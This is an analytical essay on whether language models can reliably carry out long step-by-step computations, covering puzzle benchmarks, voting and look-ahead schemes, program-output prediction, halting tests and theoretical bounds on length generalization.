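By 2025, companies were using reinforcement learning to train models to write long passages of reasoning before they answered. Researchers at Apple tested several of these reasoning models on puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
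- In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces in a row must change sides by sliding or jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. As they approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their length limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference in the two puzzles where it was tried. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

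Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the solution to a 12-disk puzzle but not a 13-disk one. Some models also stopped early on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The Apple researchers had also marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which is impossible.

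Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but the collapse remained. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and in the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen concedes that the collapse on Hanoi came well before the output limit, and suggests that models stopped because they misjudged how much they could write. That misjudgment could explain an incomplete list of moves but not an illegal move near the beginning.

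The criticisms account for some of the failures on the largest puzzles but not for the whole collapse. The simple formula doesn't account for it either, because individual moves became less reliable in larger puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves. If that means it solved 95% of them, a constant per-move accuracy would give it about a 66% chance with eight disks, but the solutions in its reasoning were almost always wrong from that size on. It also made its first mistake after about 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12.

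Writing a correct program is good evidence that a model knows the procedure, and for Hanoi it is also the better way to get the moves. It wouldn't help with the century program, which people already have but can't run for long enough.

### Longer runs

Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple results as failures to carry out a known plan, which do not necessarily show an inability to reason. Their own task gave models both the plan and the facts, and reasoning models did much better on it. Mistakes in the record did not affect these models, even when every earlier total was wrong. The models did not refer to their earlier answers, and each turn's reasoning was removed before the next turn.

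Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that had to answer directly managed about six at most. GPT-5, which wrote out its reasoning, managed 2,176, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432 and Grok 4 with 384. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 0.9999. A network can in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so they repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to parallelize. Written reasoning again made a large difference.

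Another approach is to break the text into segments. In *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Liao (2026) offers a proof that reliability must decay exponentially along an unbroken chain of reasoning, and concludes that long work has to be split up. But the proof assumes that each step erases at least a fixed share of the difference between being on the right track and being on the wrong one, which is most of what Liao set out to show. The experimental evidence for using segments is stronger than this proof.

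*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to a language model handled a single move, so the model never had to process a long record. The system discarded answers that showed signs of unreliability, and it kept sampling answers for each move until one led every other by a set number of votes, k.

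A short calculation shows why this can work. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers are the same. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each answer is correct with probability p = 0.99, taking a single answer per move would almost certainly lead to a mistake within a thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million, so a million moves would contain about one mistake on average. Requiring a lead of four would give a 99% chance of completing a million moves without a mistake. Each extra vote adds little computation compared with the gain in reliability.

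Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly. They used a weaker model that didn't write out its reasoning, and they left its earlier answers in the text, so those answers probably had the same harmful influence on every vote at a given turn.

### Steps that voting does not repair

The calculation gives the opposite result when p is below one half. If a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer wins 23% of votes that require a lead of three and under 2% of those that require a lead of ten.

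In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping. They gave models the solution method and asked for one move at a time, with only the current position in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time, which explains why voting works so well there. On Checkers Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most moves, but in larger puzzles they got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

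Their remedy is to look ahead. At each move, the system first samples several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model continue for eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the disputed move. A wrong move may lead to an obvious difficulty a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. Starting one move earlier can also help, because GPT-5.2 sometimes got a move wrong when it came first in a response but right when it followed an easier one.

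The table gives GPT-5.2's success rate over 50 runs of each puzzle.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves needed | One move per call | With voting | With looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting always succeeded with 14 pieces of each colour, never with 15, and nearly always with 16, whereas success would fall steadily down each column if errors simply accumulated with length. Whether a run succeeded depended on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model consistently got wrong.

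For one model, Qwen3, looking ahead did slightly worse than voting when there were 14 pieces of each colour. The system looks ahead only when the model's first answers disagree, so it accepts a mistake that the model makes every time. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining several models, which might expose some of these mistakes.

Pushkin and Abbé could find the difficult moves because they knew the right move in every position. Someone without that knowledge who tried voting on the puzzle with 14 pieces of each colour would have seen it succeed in all 50 runs, with no warning that it would fail every time at the next size up.

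## How well do language models predict the output of real programs?

Checkers Jumping has the same rules for any number of pieces, and addition works the same way for numbers of any length. But a model that predicts what programs do has to take new rules from each program's text, as it would for the century program. Programs also supply almost unlimited test questions, because a computer can produce the right answer for any program that finishes in a reasonable time.

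### Reading programs one character at a time

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained recurrent networks with about 2.5 million weights to read short Python programs and write their output. The networks read one character at a time and had to learn even the meaning of "+" from examples. One program starts with 8584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1500 and 7567, and prints 25011.

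A generator built the programs at random from arithmetic, variable assignments, if-statements and loops. Zaremba and Sutskever controlled the difficulty by setting how many digits the numbers had and how many times the generator combined one operation with another. They allowed no nested loops and kept the number of repetitions small, because the network read each program only once and had a fixed amount of memory.

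Training only on programs of the target difficulty worked poorly, and moving gradually from easy programs to harder ones sometimes worked even worse. The best method followed this gradual sequence but mixed in programs of every difficulty from the start. Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that the gradual sequence alone can do badly because a network trained only on five-digit numbers uses its whole memory to store them, then has to reorganize that memory to fit a sixth digit.

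Even the best networks often predicted the wrong number. For a program that starts with 1079 and adds 4729 ten times, one gave 48009 instead of 48369. For 13 × 9201, it gave 119533 instead of 119613. As with the multiplication models in *Faith and Fate*, the digits at both ends were right and the errors were in the middle. These examples overstate the network's accuracy, because the experimenters gave it the correct earlier digits before it predicted each new one.

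Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledged they didn't know how much the networks relied on memorization. Their test programs came from the same generator, at the same settings, as the training programs. They pointed out that a network could memorize all the sums of two-digit numbers and use them to add longer numbers two digits at a time, which would often give the right answer but isn't a correct method of addition.

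### A minute's work for a programmer

Later language models learned from large amounts of human-written code, so researchers could test them on more varied programs. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built the *CRUXEval* test by having a language model write 102,000 short Python functions and running them to get the correct outputs. They removed functions that needed difficult arithmetic or took a long time to run, then picked 800 of the rest at random. Each function is 3 to 13 lines long, and the researchers judged that a good programmer could work out its output mentally in about a minute.

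One function removes every "a" from the end of a string, then every "e" from the end of what remains. For the input "xxxxaaee", the first step changes nothing because the string ends in "e". The second step removes the two e's and leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the function had gone back to remove the a's.

GPT-4, the best model tested at the time, got 63% of the outputs right when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned in writing first. Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller model on nearly 140,000 similar examples, half of which used the test functions themselves with different inputs, but its accuracy levelled off below 70%.

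### Training on records of programs running

Ordinary code shows a model what programs look like but not what happens when they run. *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, a language model from Meta with 32 billion weights that was also trained on records of running programs. The records cover more than 120 million Python functions and give the values of the variables before and after each line. For the string function above, a record would show that the first step leaves "xxxxaaee" unchanged and the second shortens it to "xxxxaa".

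The team measured the effect of these records by comparing smaller models with 8 billion weights. Adding the records to the training data raised accuracy at predicting CRUXEval's outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%, but barely changed the score for fixing bugs in real software, which went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

The full model predicted 58% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly, 88% when it wrote out the state after every line, and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language. Reasoning in language took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for the line-by-line record. About 97% of the individual states in those records were exactly right, but mistakes in the rest made 12% of the final outputs wrong.

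A useful predictor for the century program would have to make the kind of jump on which Code World Model scored 58%.

### Jumping ahead

In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to make such jumps. A debugger lets programmers pause a program, inspect its variables, and move to the next line or to a chosen line further ahead. A neural debugger is a language model that predicts what the programmer would see after each of these actions.

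After this training, Code World Model could jump to a function's result with 77.9% accuracy on CRUXEval, or 83.2% when the prompt also identified the line that returns the result. A model with 1.8 billion weights, trained from scratch, reached 48.0% and 57.7% respectively. Accuracy on single steps levelled off early in training, but accuracy on jumps kept improving, so more training might improve the jumps further.

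Beck and colleagues then gave the models more or fewer of the intermediate states, to vary the share of the run they had to skip. Accuracy fell as that share grew, and it fell more steeply for the small model. Most errors were in the values of variables, and the models were better at predicting which line the program would reach.

Even the longest of these jumps covered only one short function. The experiment measured each jump as a share of that function's states, so the results don't show how accuracy would change on a run a thousand times as long.

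### The same functions with new inputs

By 2026, the best models had almost perfect scores on CRUXEval. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested whether models still did well when the questions changed slightly. For each of 684 CRUXEval functions, they made ten new inputs by altering the original input.

| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Functions with every new output right |
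|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were indistinguishable by their scores on the original inputs alone. GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to about 76% when the researchers kept the original inputs but renamed the variables or rewrote the code without changing its behavior.

One possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 had seen the published questions and answers in training. This would fit with another result, in which GPT-5.2 lost its advantage on the original inputs when the researchers added instructions about data types and errors to the standard prompt. It then scored 76% on both the original and the new inputs. The extra instructions made it report some errors that didn't occur, but these account for only part of the drop in its score.

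The researchers also counted the decisions a program made as it ran, such as whether to repeat a loop or which branch of an if-statement to follow. The 14 models averaged 58.5% accuracy on runs with at most one decision and 33.7% on runs with more than 27. Accuracy fell unevenly between these extremes, and its overall association with the number of decisions was weak.

Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, since the runs it predicted correctly tended to have more decisions than those it got wrong. It made very few mistakes, so this reversed pattern is based on few cases, but there was no sign that branching made the task harder for it. Eleven of the 14 models had 14 billion weights or fewer, so the average is a poor guide to the strongest models.

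The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. On inputs that make a function stop with an error, GPT-5.2 identified the error 15% of the time with the standard prompt, which asks for an output and doesn't mention errors. When the prompt did mention errors, GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro improved from 49% to 98%. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from the models' assumptions about what kind of answer to give.

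### Shorter and longer runs of the same program

CRUXEval's functions are all short. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 400 cases built from 371 longer programs in Python and C++. Most of the programs are solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. The others are 30 textbook algorithms and one routine from NetworkX, a widely used library for analysing networks. The NetworkX routine supplies 30 of the cases, each with a different input.

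Each case has four questions about one program. Two ask for its final output, first on an input that leads to a shorter run and then on one that leads to a longer run. The other two ask for the values of certain variables in the longer run, partway through a loop and just after the loop ends. The models had to answer without running any code.

One of the contest programs reads a string of 0s and 1s. It combines the bits of every unbroken stretch of the string from left to right with NAND, an operation that gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. It then counts the stretches whose result is 1.

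At each bit, it needs only z, the number of stretches ending there that give 0, and w, the number that give 1. It doesn't have to examine each stretch separately.

- If the next bit is 0, every stretch that continues to it gives 1, and the new stretch made of that bit alone gives 0. So z becomes 1, and w becomes the old z + w.
- If the next bit is 1, every continuing stretch changes its result, and the new one-bit stretch gives 1. So z becomes the old w, and w becomes the old z + 1.

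After each bit, the program adds the new w to a running total. The shorter input is 00110:

| Bit | z | w | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. For the longer input, which is 01 repeated 501 times (1,002 bits), it prints 251,502. The correct answer to the question about the middle of the loop, after 501 bits, is that w is 500 and the total is 63,250.

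The longer run has 200 times as many steps, but its total follows a pattern. It is 2 after the first 01, then 6, 12 and 20, and in general k(k + 1) after k repetitions. For k = 501, this gives 501 × 502 = 251,502, so a model using the formula could skip almost all the steps. A random string of the same length would have no such shortcut. Chen and colleagues note that a correct answer doesn't show whether a model followed the steps, found a formula or recognized a familiar algorithm.

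The study tested four models, three of them with extended reasoning both on and off. The table gives the share of right answers out of 400 for each kind of question, counting missing answers as wrong.

| Model and setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
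| GLM-5.3, reasoning on | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models with reasoning on scored 82% to 93% on the shorter runs but 44% to 77% on the longer ones. A model's short-run score would therefore have been a poor guide to how far its accuracy would fall on longer runs.

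The Python programs allow a more direct comparison, because Chen and colleagues could match each model's answers about a shorter and a longer run of the same program. Of the 2,397 pairs, 528 had a right answer for the shorter run and a wrong one for the longer run, while 147 had the reverse. Accuracy was 15.9 percentage points lower on the longer runs (95% interval 12.1 to 20.1).

With reasoning on, 339 answers became wrong and 26 became right, compared with 189 and 121 with reasoning off. Some programs have only a few possible outputs, so lucky guesses may explain some of the changes in both directions when models don't reason.

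### Whether length itself is to blame

Chen and colleagues caution that the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a longer run, because a new input can also make the program take different branches, produce larger numbers or require a longer answer. They did not measure how many pairs kept the same branches, or run a control that changed only the number of repetitions.

A further analysis compared answers to the same kind of question, adjusting for the model, the program's source and the amount of data the program held in memory. A run with twice as many steps had about 5% higher odds of a wrong answer, but the 95% interval ran from 1% lower to 11% higher. If a model carried out every step with the same small risk of error, doubling the steps would nearly double a low error rate. The weak association suggests that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty across such varied programs,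 perhaps because some long runs have simple patterns.

The NetworkX routine was far harder to predict than the other programs. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning on answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, all 6 about final outputs, and no other setting produced a correct answer. One routine can't represent library code in general, but a user who knew only the average score would have badly overestimated how well the models could predict this one.

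Chen and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5.6 Sol a correct general fact about how each of 12 difficult programs worked, such as a rule linking one step to the next. This raised the number of right answers from 24 to 26 out of 36 when the model gave only an answer, but the number stayed at 24 when it also had to explain its answer. The trial was too small to show whether such facts help. In some explanations, the model stated the rule correctly but still gave the wrong output because it made an arithmetic mistake or misread the input.

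Settling disputes by binary search depends on intermediate values, so the low scores on those values are also a problem for that method. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted 77.0% of the final outputs of longer runs but only 65.5% of the values inside their loops. The questions about loop values required a structured answer with several numbers, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But a predictor can evidently get an output right without being able to supply the intermediate states that would help somebody confirm it.

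### When running the program can't settle the answer

The experimenters could answer all the questions so far by running the program. Running a program doesn't always show whether it will ever stop, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every program. Running a program also can't show that it stops on every possible input when there are too many inputs to try.

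Spiess and colleagues found a few programs that never finished on their altered inputs. They stopped any run that reached five seconds, then read the 11 programs that had timed out and confirmed that all of them contained infinite loops. With the standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro recognized 64% of these cases and GPT-5.2 recognized none.

*CWM* tested whether two models, Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, could tell if a program always stops. It used 230 Python programs, half of which always stop. Both models got about 94% right when they reasoned first. When they answered directly, Code World Model got 37% and Qwen3-32B got 49%, while always answering "it stops" would have scored 50%. For a program that doesn't always stop, the model also had to name an input on which the program would run forever. An input counted if the program was still running after five seconds, so a model could get credit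 for an input on which the program would have stopped later.

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, using 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for software-verification tools. Models had to predict whether each program stops on every input, and about two-thirds of the programs do. If a model answered that a program could run forever, it also had to supply a diagram, called a witness, of the program's states and the steps between them, including a cycle that the program could repeat endlessly. A separate verification tool then checked whether the program could follow the path in the diagram.

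The competition's scoring punishes overconfidence. A correct answer that a program always stops earns 2 points, and a wrong one loses 32, while "unknown" scores zero. If p is the probability that the program always stops, giving that answer is worthwhile only when

2p − 32(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must exceed about 94%. A correct answer that a program can run forever earns 1 point with a valid witness and nothing without one, and a wrong one loses 16.

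Sultan and colleagues therefore asked each model ten times and recorded "unknown" unless all ten verdicts agreed. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895, because many of its mistakes were in cases where its verdicts disagreed. With the same method, GPT-5 scored 3,520, which would have placed it second in the competition. The comparison is rough because the models and the competing verification tools used different amounts and kinds of computation.

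GPT-5's verdicts were very accurate even without voting. On a measure that penalizes both false claims and missed cases, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 for programs that always stop and 0.97 for those that can run forever. But it gave a valid witness for only 41.4% of the programs it correctly said could run forever, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 40.7%. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so its other witnesses failed because the tool could not confirm the path they described.

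The models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads of instructions at once. Renaming functions and variables did not affect performance, which is some evidence that the models weren't simply recalling published answers.

The task may be hard partly because of the form the witness must take. For 40 short programs, Sultan and colleagues asked for a condition on the inputs instead of a diagram. The condition, such as "x is negative and y is zero", had to describe exactly when the program runs forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct condition 87% of the time, compared with 80% for diagrams of the same programs. On another 40 programs, which involved products and squares, it gave a correct condition 77% of the time.

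The condition is easier to read than the diagram but doesn't replace it as evidence. The researchers scored the condition by automatically checking whether it was logically equivalent to one that people had worked out beforehand. Without that reference condition, someone would still have to prove that the program runs forever on the inputs the condition describes.

A user doesn't need to trust the model when it provides a valid witness. But GPT-5 provided no valid witness for 58.6% of its correct verdicts that a program could run forever, and the competition's scoring didn't require a proof for verdicts that a program always stops. In both cases, a user would have only the model's record to rely on, and that record comes entirely from programs whose behaviour somebody had already established. High accuracy on those programs is weak evidence that a model would be right about a program that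 searches for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and stops only if it finds one.

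## Can the point of failure be known in advance?

Testers can use a predictor's record to bound its error rate, but only for the kind of question they tested. Suppose a predictor has an unknown error rate p and answers N randomly chosen questions. The chance that it gets them all right is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which is 5% when pN is about 3. After N tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/N.

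For a network that got 10,000 random sums of up to 20 digits right, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.03%. If the lengths were spread evenly, only 500 of those sums had exactly 20 digits, so the limit for 20-digit sums is 0.6%. No 21-digit sums were tested, so the results set no limit on the error rate for them.

The calculation also assumes that the tester chose the network before testing it. Someone who tests ten networks and keeps one that passed every test must use a limit of about 5.3/N for the same confidence.

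Extending the limit to longer inputs takes an assumption about what the network might have learned.

### Learning a rule in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees the correct answers for all inputs up to some length, guesses a rule, and may revise its guess as it sees longer inputs. The learner identifies the rule in the limit if, from some length on, its guess is right and stays the same. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) describes a simple way to do this, in which the learner lists all the candidate rules from simplest to most complex and always guesses the first one that fits the answers seen so far. Each wrong rule ahead of the right one gives a wrong answer on some input, so the learner eventually discards it.

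This works for almost any class of rules that a computer can list, including many that transformers don't learn in practice. It also doesn't show when the learner has succeeded, because a wrong rule may make its first mistake on an input longer than any seen so far.

Huang and colleagues (2024) asked which rules an idealized transformer learner would identify. For each length n, the learner considers transformers that can read n tokens and that match the target on every input up to length n/2. It picks one with nearly the lowest penalty, which grows with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. The penalty also discourages attention based on position alone, because such attention could link distant positions that never occurred together in the shorter inputs.

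Huang and colleagues proved that this learner succeeds from some length N₀ onwards, with its penalty staying bounded, if and only if a single restricted procedure computes the target at every length. The procedure may use positions only in a repeating pattern, such as odd and even, or within a fixed short distance, such as the previous token. The bounded penalty leaves only finitely many procedures to consider, and each wrong one fails at some length.

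C-RASP, the more precise relative of RASP-L, is a language for writing such procedures. Each line of a program computes a value at every position in a text, using only that position and earlier ones. A line can do one of four things:

- check whether the current symbol is, say, an a
- combine earlier true-or-false lines with "and", "or" and "not"
- count the positions so far where an earlier line is true
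- multiply counts by fixed whole numbers, add them up and compare the total with a constant.

The program accepts the text if its last line is true at the last position. For example, a program that checks for balanced brackets nested at most four deep subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The difference must stay between 0 and 4 and end at 0. This program has depth two because it counts the positions where the difference is outside that range, and the difference is itself calculated from counts. A program that checks for more a's than b's has depth one. Huang and colleagues' version adds the limited use of positions described above.

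They also proved that some tasks lie outside this class. Suppose Alice has the first half of a text and Bob has the second. For any procedure in the class, Alice can send Bob everything he needs using a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. But to copy 1,000 random bits from Alice's half, Bob would need all 1,000. So copying arbitrary strings is outside the class, as is ordinary addition.

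The predictions held up well in experiments. Eight algorithmic tasks fitted the theory, as did the formal languages described earlier. Networks failed to generalize even on a rule that looks trivial, which is to check whether the last symbol other than e is a b. But Huang and colleagues chose their training settings partly by looking at accuracy on texts of up to almost 100 tokens, twice the training length. Only the results from 101 to 150 tokens are a clean test, and somebody without answers beyond 50 tokens couldn't have chosen the settings this way. The theory also gives no value for N₀, so it predicts whether a network can generalize but not how long its training inputs must be.

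### How long is long enough?

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first bounds on how long training inputs must be for a transformer to generalize to longer ones. The bounds apply to idealized transformers with one or two layers. The proof replaces each long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect. For example, suppose two networks respond only to the proportions of the symbols in a text. A million-symbol text with 30% a's and 70% b's has the same effect on them as a ten-symbol text with three a's and seven b's. If the networks agree on every ten-symbol text, they must also agree on the long one.

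For one layer, the length that suffices is at most proportional to the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and L measures the size of the weights. Δ is the period with which positions repeat, S is the number of different symbols, τ is the number of places local attention reaches back, and ε is the allowed error. Halving the allowed error multiplies the second expression by four, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128. The expressions are upper limits, so a real network may need much less.

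In one experiment, small networks had to report the average of the bits at every pth position. As the test inputs grew longer, the error levelled off, at a lower value after training on longer inputs and at a higher value when p was larger. A task like this may have no point of failure, and a tester who sees the error level off has some reason to expect it to stay level on even longer inputs. The same may not hold for addition, because one digit can change every later carry in a sum, while one extra symbol hardly changes the average of a long input.

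Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound on average error that requires long inputs to be statistically similar to short ones. They point out that no bound could exist if long inputs contained symbols that never appeared in short ones, because those symbols could first appear at any length.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* addresses the number of training texts as well as their length. It considers transformers that round every number to a fixed precision and have no positional encoding. Such a network can't lose information it has recorded about a text. Comparing the trained network with the correct one therefore takes at most C stages, and any difference between them appears by the last stage.

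With s equally likely symbols, each new symbol has at least a 1/s chance of moving the comparison to the next stage. A text that stops early may give no information about behaviour on long texts. The table shows this calculation for s = 2 and C = 10.

| Length of training texts | Minimum chance that a text completes the chain | Texts needed, as a multiple of the fewest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | No number gives a guarantee |
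| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 15 | 15.1% | 6.6 |
| 20 | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 97.9% | 1.02 |

Doubling text length from 10 to 20 therefore helps as much as collecting about 600 times as many texts. Experiments with ordinary training showed a similar trade-off. In one, networks had to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared in texts five times as long as the training texts. Learning more complex targets took more and longer texts, while the size of the network being trained made little difference.

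An engineer still can't use the theorem to calculate a safe training length. The paper proves that any general limit on the length of the chain must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the network's arithmetic can represent, which is about four billion for the 32-bit arithmetic in its experiments. The paper acknowledges that its bounds do not yet give realistic figures. The bounds also cover the average error on random texts, which may almost never contain the case that matters, such as a carry that runs through every column of a sum.

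### When no formula exists

Chen and colleagues asked when it is possible to calculate a sufficient length for training inputs. Suppose a trainer knows that the right rule has complexity at most c. The length complexity is the smallest length such that any two different rules within that limit disagree on at least one input of that length or shorter. A learner that has seen every answer up to that length can rule out all but one of these rules. With only shorter inputs, two rules could still fit, and no learner could be sure which was right.

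A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. If two automata with at most c states each give the same output on every input of length up to 2c − 2, they give the same output on all longer inputs too. For 50 states, this means checking every input of up to 98 symbols.

For other classes there may be no formula. Chen and colleagues proved that a computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions define the same rule. A bound provides such an algorithm because one can compare the two rules on every input up to the bound, and if they agree on all of those inputs, they must be the same.

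*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can do this for C-RASP, even at depth two. The proof turns equations into programs. The text

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

(without the spaces) contains two x's, three y's and six z's, representing 2 × 3 = 6. A C-RASP program can check this layout by comparing counts. At every y, for example, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by the number of x's. Similar pieces handle addition and constants, and together they can represent any polynomial equation in whole numbers.

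The resulting program accepts some text if and only if the equation has a solution. Otherwise, it is equivalent to a program that rejects every text. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. The two programs may therefore agree on every text up to an enormous length before they differ, and no computable formula based on their size can limit that length.

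Restricted classes do have computable bounds:

| Class of rules | Computable bound? | Length that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata with c states | Yes | 2c − 2 |
| C-RASP, depth one, a single comparison with constants up to T | Yes | Proportional to T² |
| C-RASP, depth two, K first-layer comparisons and no added constants | Yes | T to a power proportional to K |
| C-RASP in general, depth two or more | No | No computable formula |
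| Positive C-RASP, any depth | Yes | Exponential in the size of the program |
| Transformers with fixed precision throughout | Yes | Exponential in the size of the network |

Positive C-RASP can add counts but can't subtract them, so it can check whether a text has at least 1,000 a's but not whether it has more a's than b's. It can express the same rules as transformers that round their numbers everywhere, including inside attention. The exponential length is unavoidable in the worst case. A program that accepts only a text of exactly n a's needs log₂ n binary digits to write n, so a constant of 40 binary digits can require a text of about a trillion symbols.

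Zetzsche and colleagues reduced the number of texts needed, though not their length. They proved that any two different programs in positive C-RASP, or in C-RASP of depth one, disagree on some text with a short compressed description, such as "a million a's, then a b", so a trainer could use these texts alone. Their number grows exponentially with the size of the program, whereas the earlier bound was doubly exponential.

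Izzo and colleagues' bound for two layers is consistent with the negative result because their networks respond gradually to small changes in proportions, while a C-RASP program can change its answer when a count changes by one.

### What the negative result means for a trained network

The theorem rules out a general formula, but it doesn't show that any particular network will fail. Every C-RASP rule has some sufficient length, and a mathematician can find that length for a simple rule such as "more a's than b's". Also, under the theorem, a network fails if it is wrong on even one text in a trillion. Because real hardware rounds its numbers, the exponential bound may be more relevant, but it is far too large to help an engineer.

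The positive results also assume more than an engineer has. They require a learner that fits every text up to the required length and finds the correct rule among those that fit. They also require a limit on the complexity of the correct rule, and that limit may be unknown when the rule has to judge difficult research.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* suggests that real networks may fail on long inputs partly because they would need impractically long training texts. This can't explain why Zhou and colleagues' ten addition networks differed so much on 100-digit sums, since all ten had the same training data. At least one did well, so the data were sufficient, and the others must have failed because of how their training went.

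For the century program, no general formula can calculate how long the trial runs must be, and this holds for a perfect learner as well as for transformers. Suppose we only want to predict whether a program has stopped by time t. If a formula could calculate from a program's length how long we had to watch it, we could use that formula to determine whether any program ever stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

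### Does the predictor give any warning?

Even if nobody can calculate the point of failure, users might notice signs of it. Low confidence may be one sign. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes a common confidence score, the average log probability a model gives its output tokens.

Such an average can hide a single doubtful digit. Suppose a network gives 99 digits of an answer a probability of 0.9999 each and the last one 0.5. The score corresponds to 99.3% per digit, but these probabilities give the whole answer only about a 50% chance of being right. Most errors in Zhou and colleagues' 100-digit sums were single wrong digits, so the lowest digit probability in an answer might be a better warning than the average.

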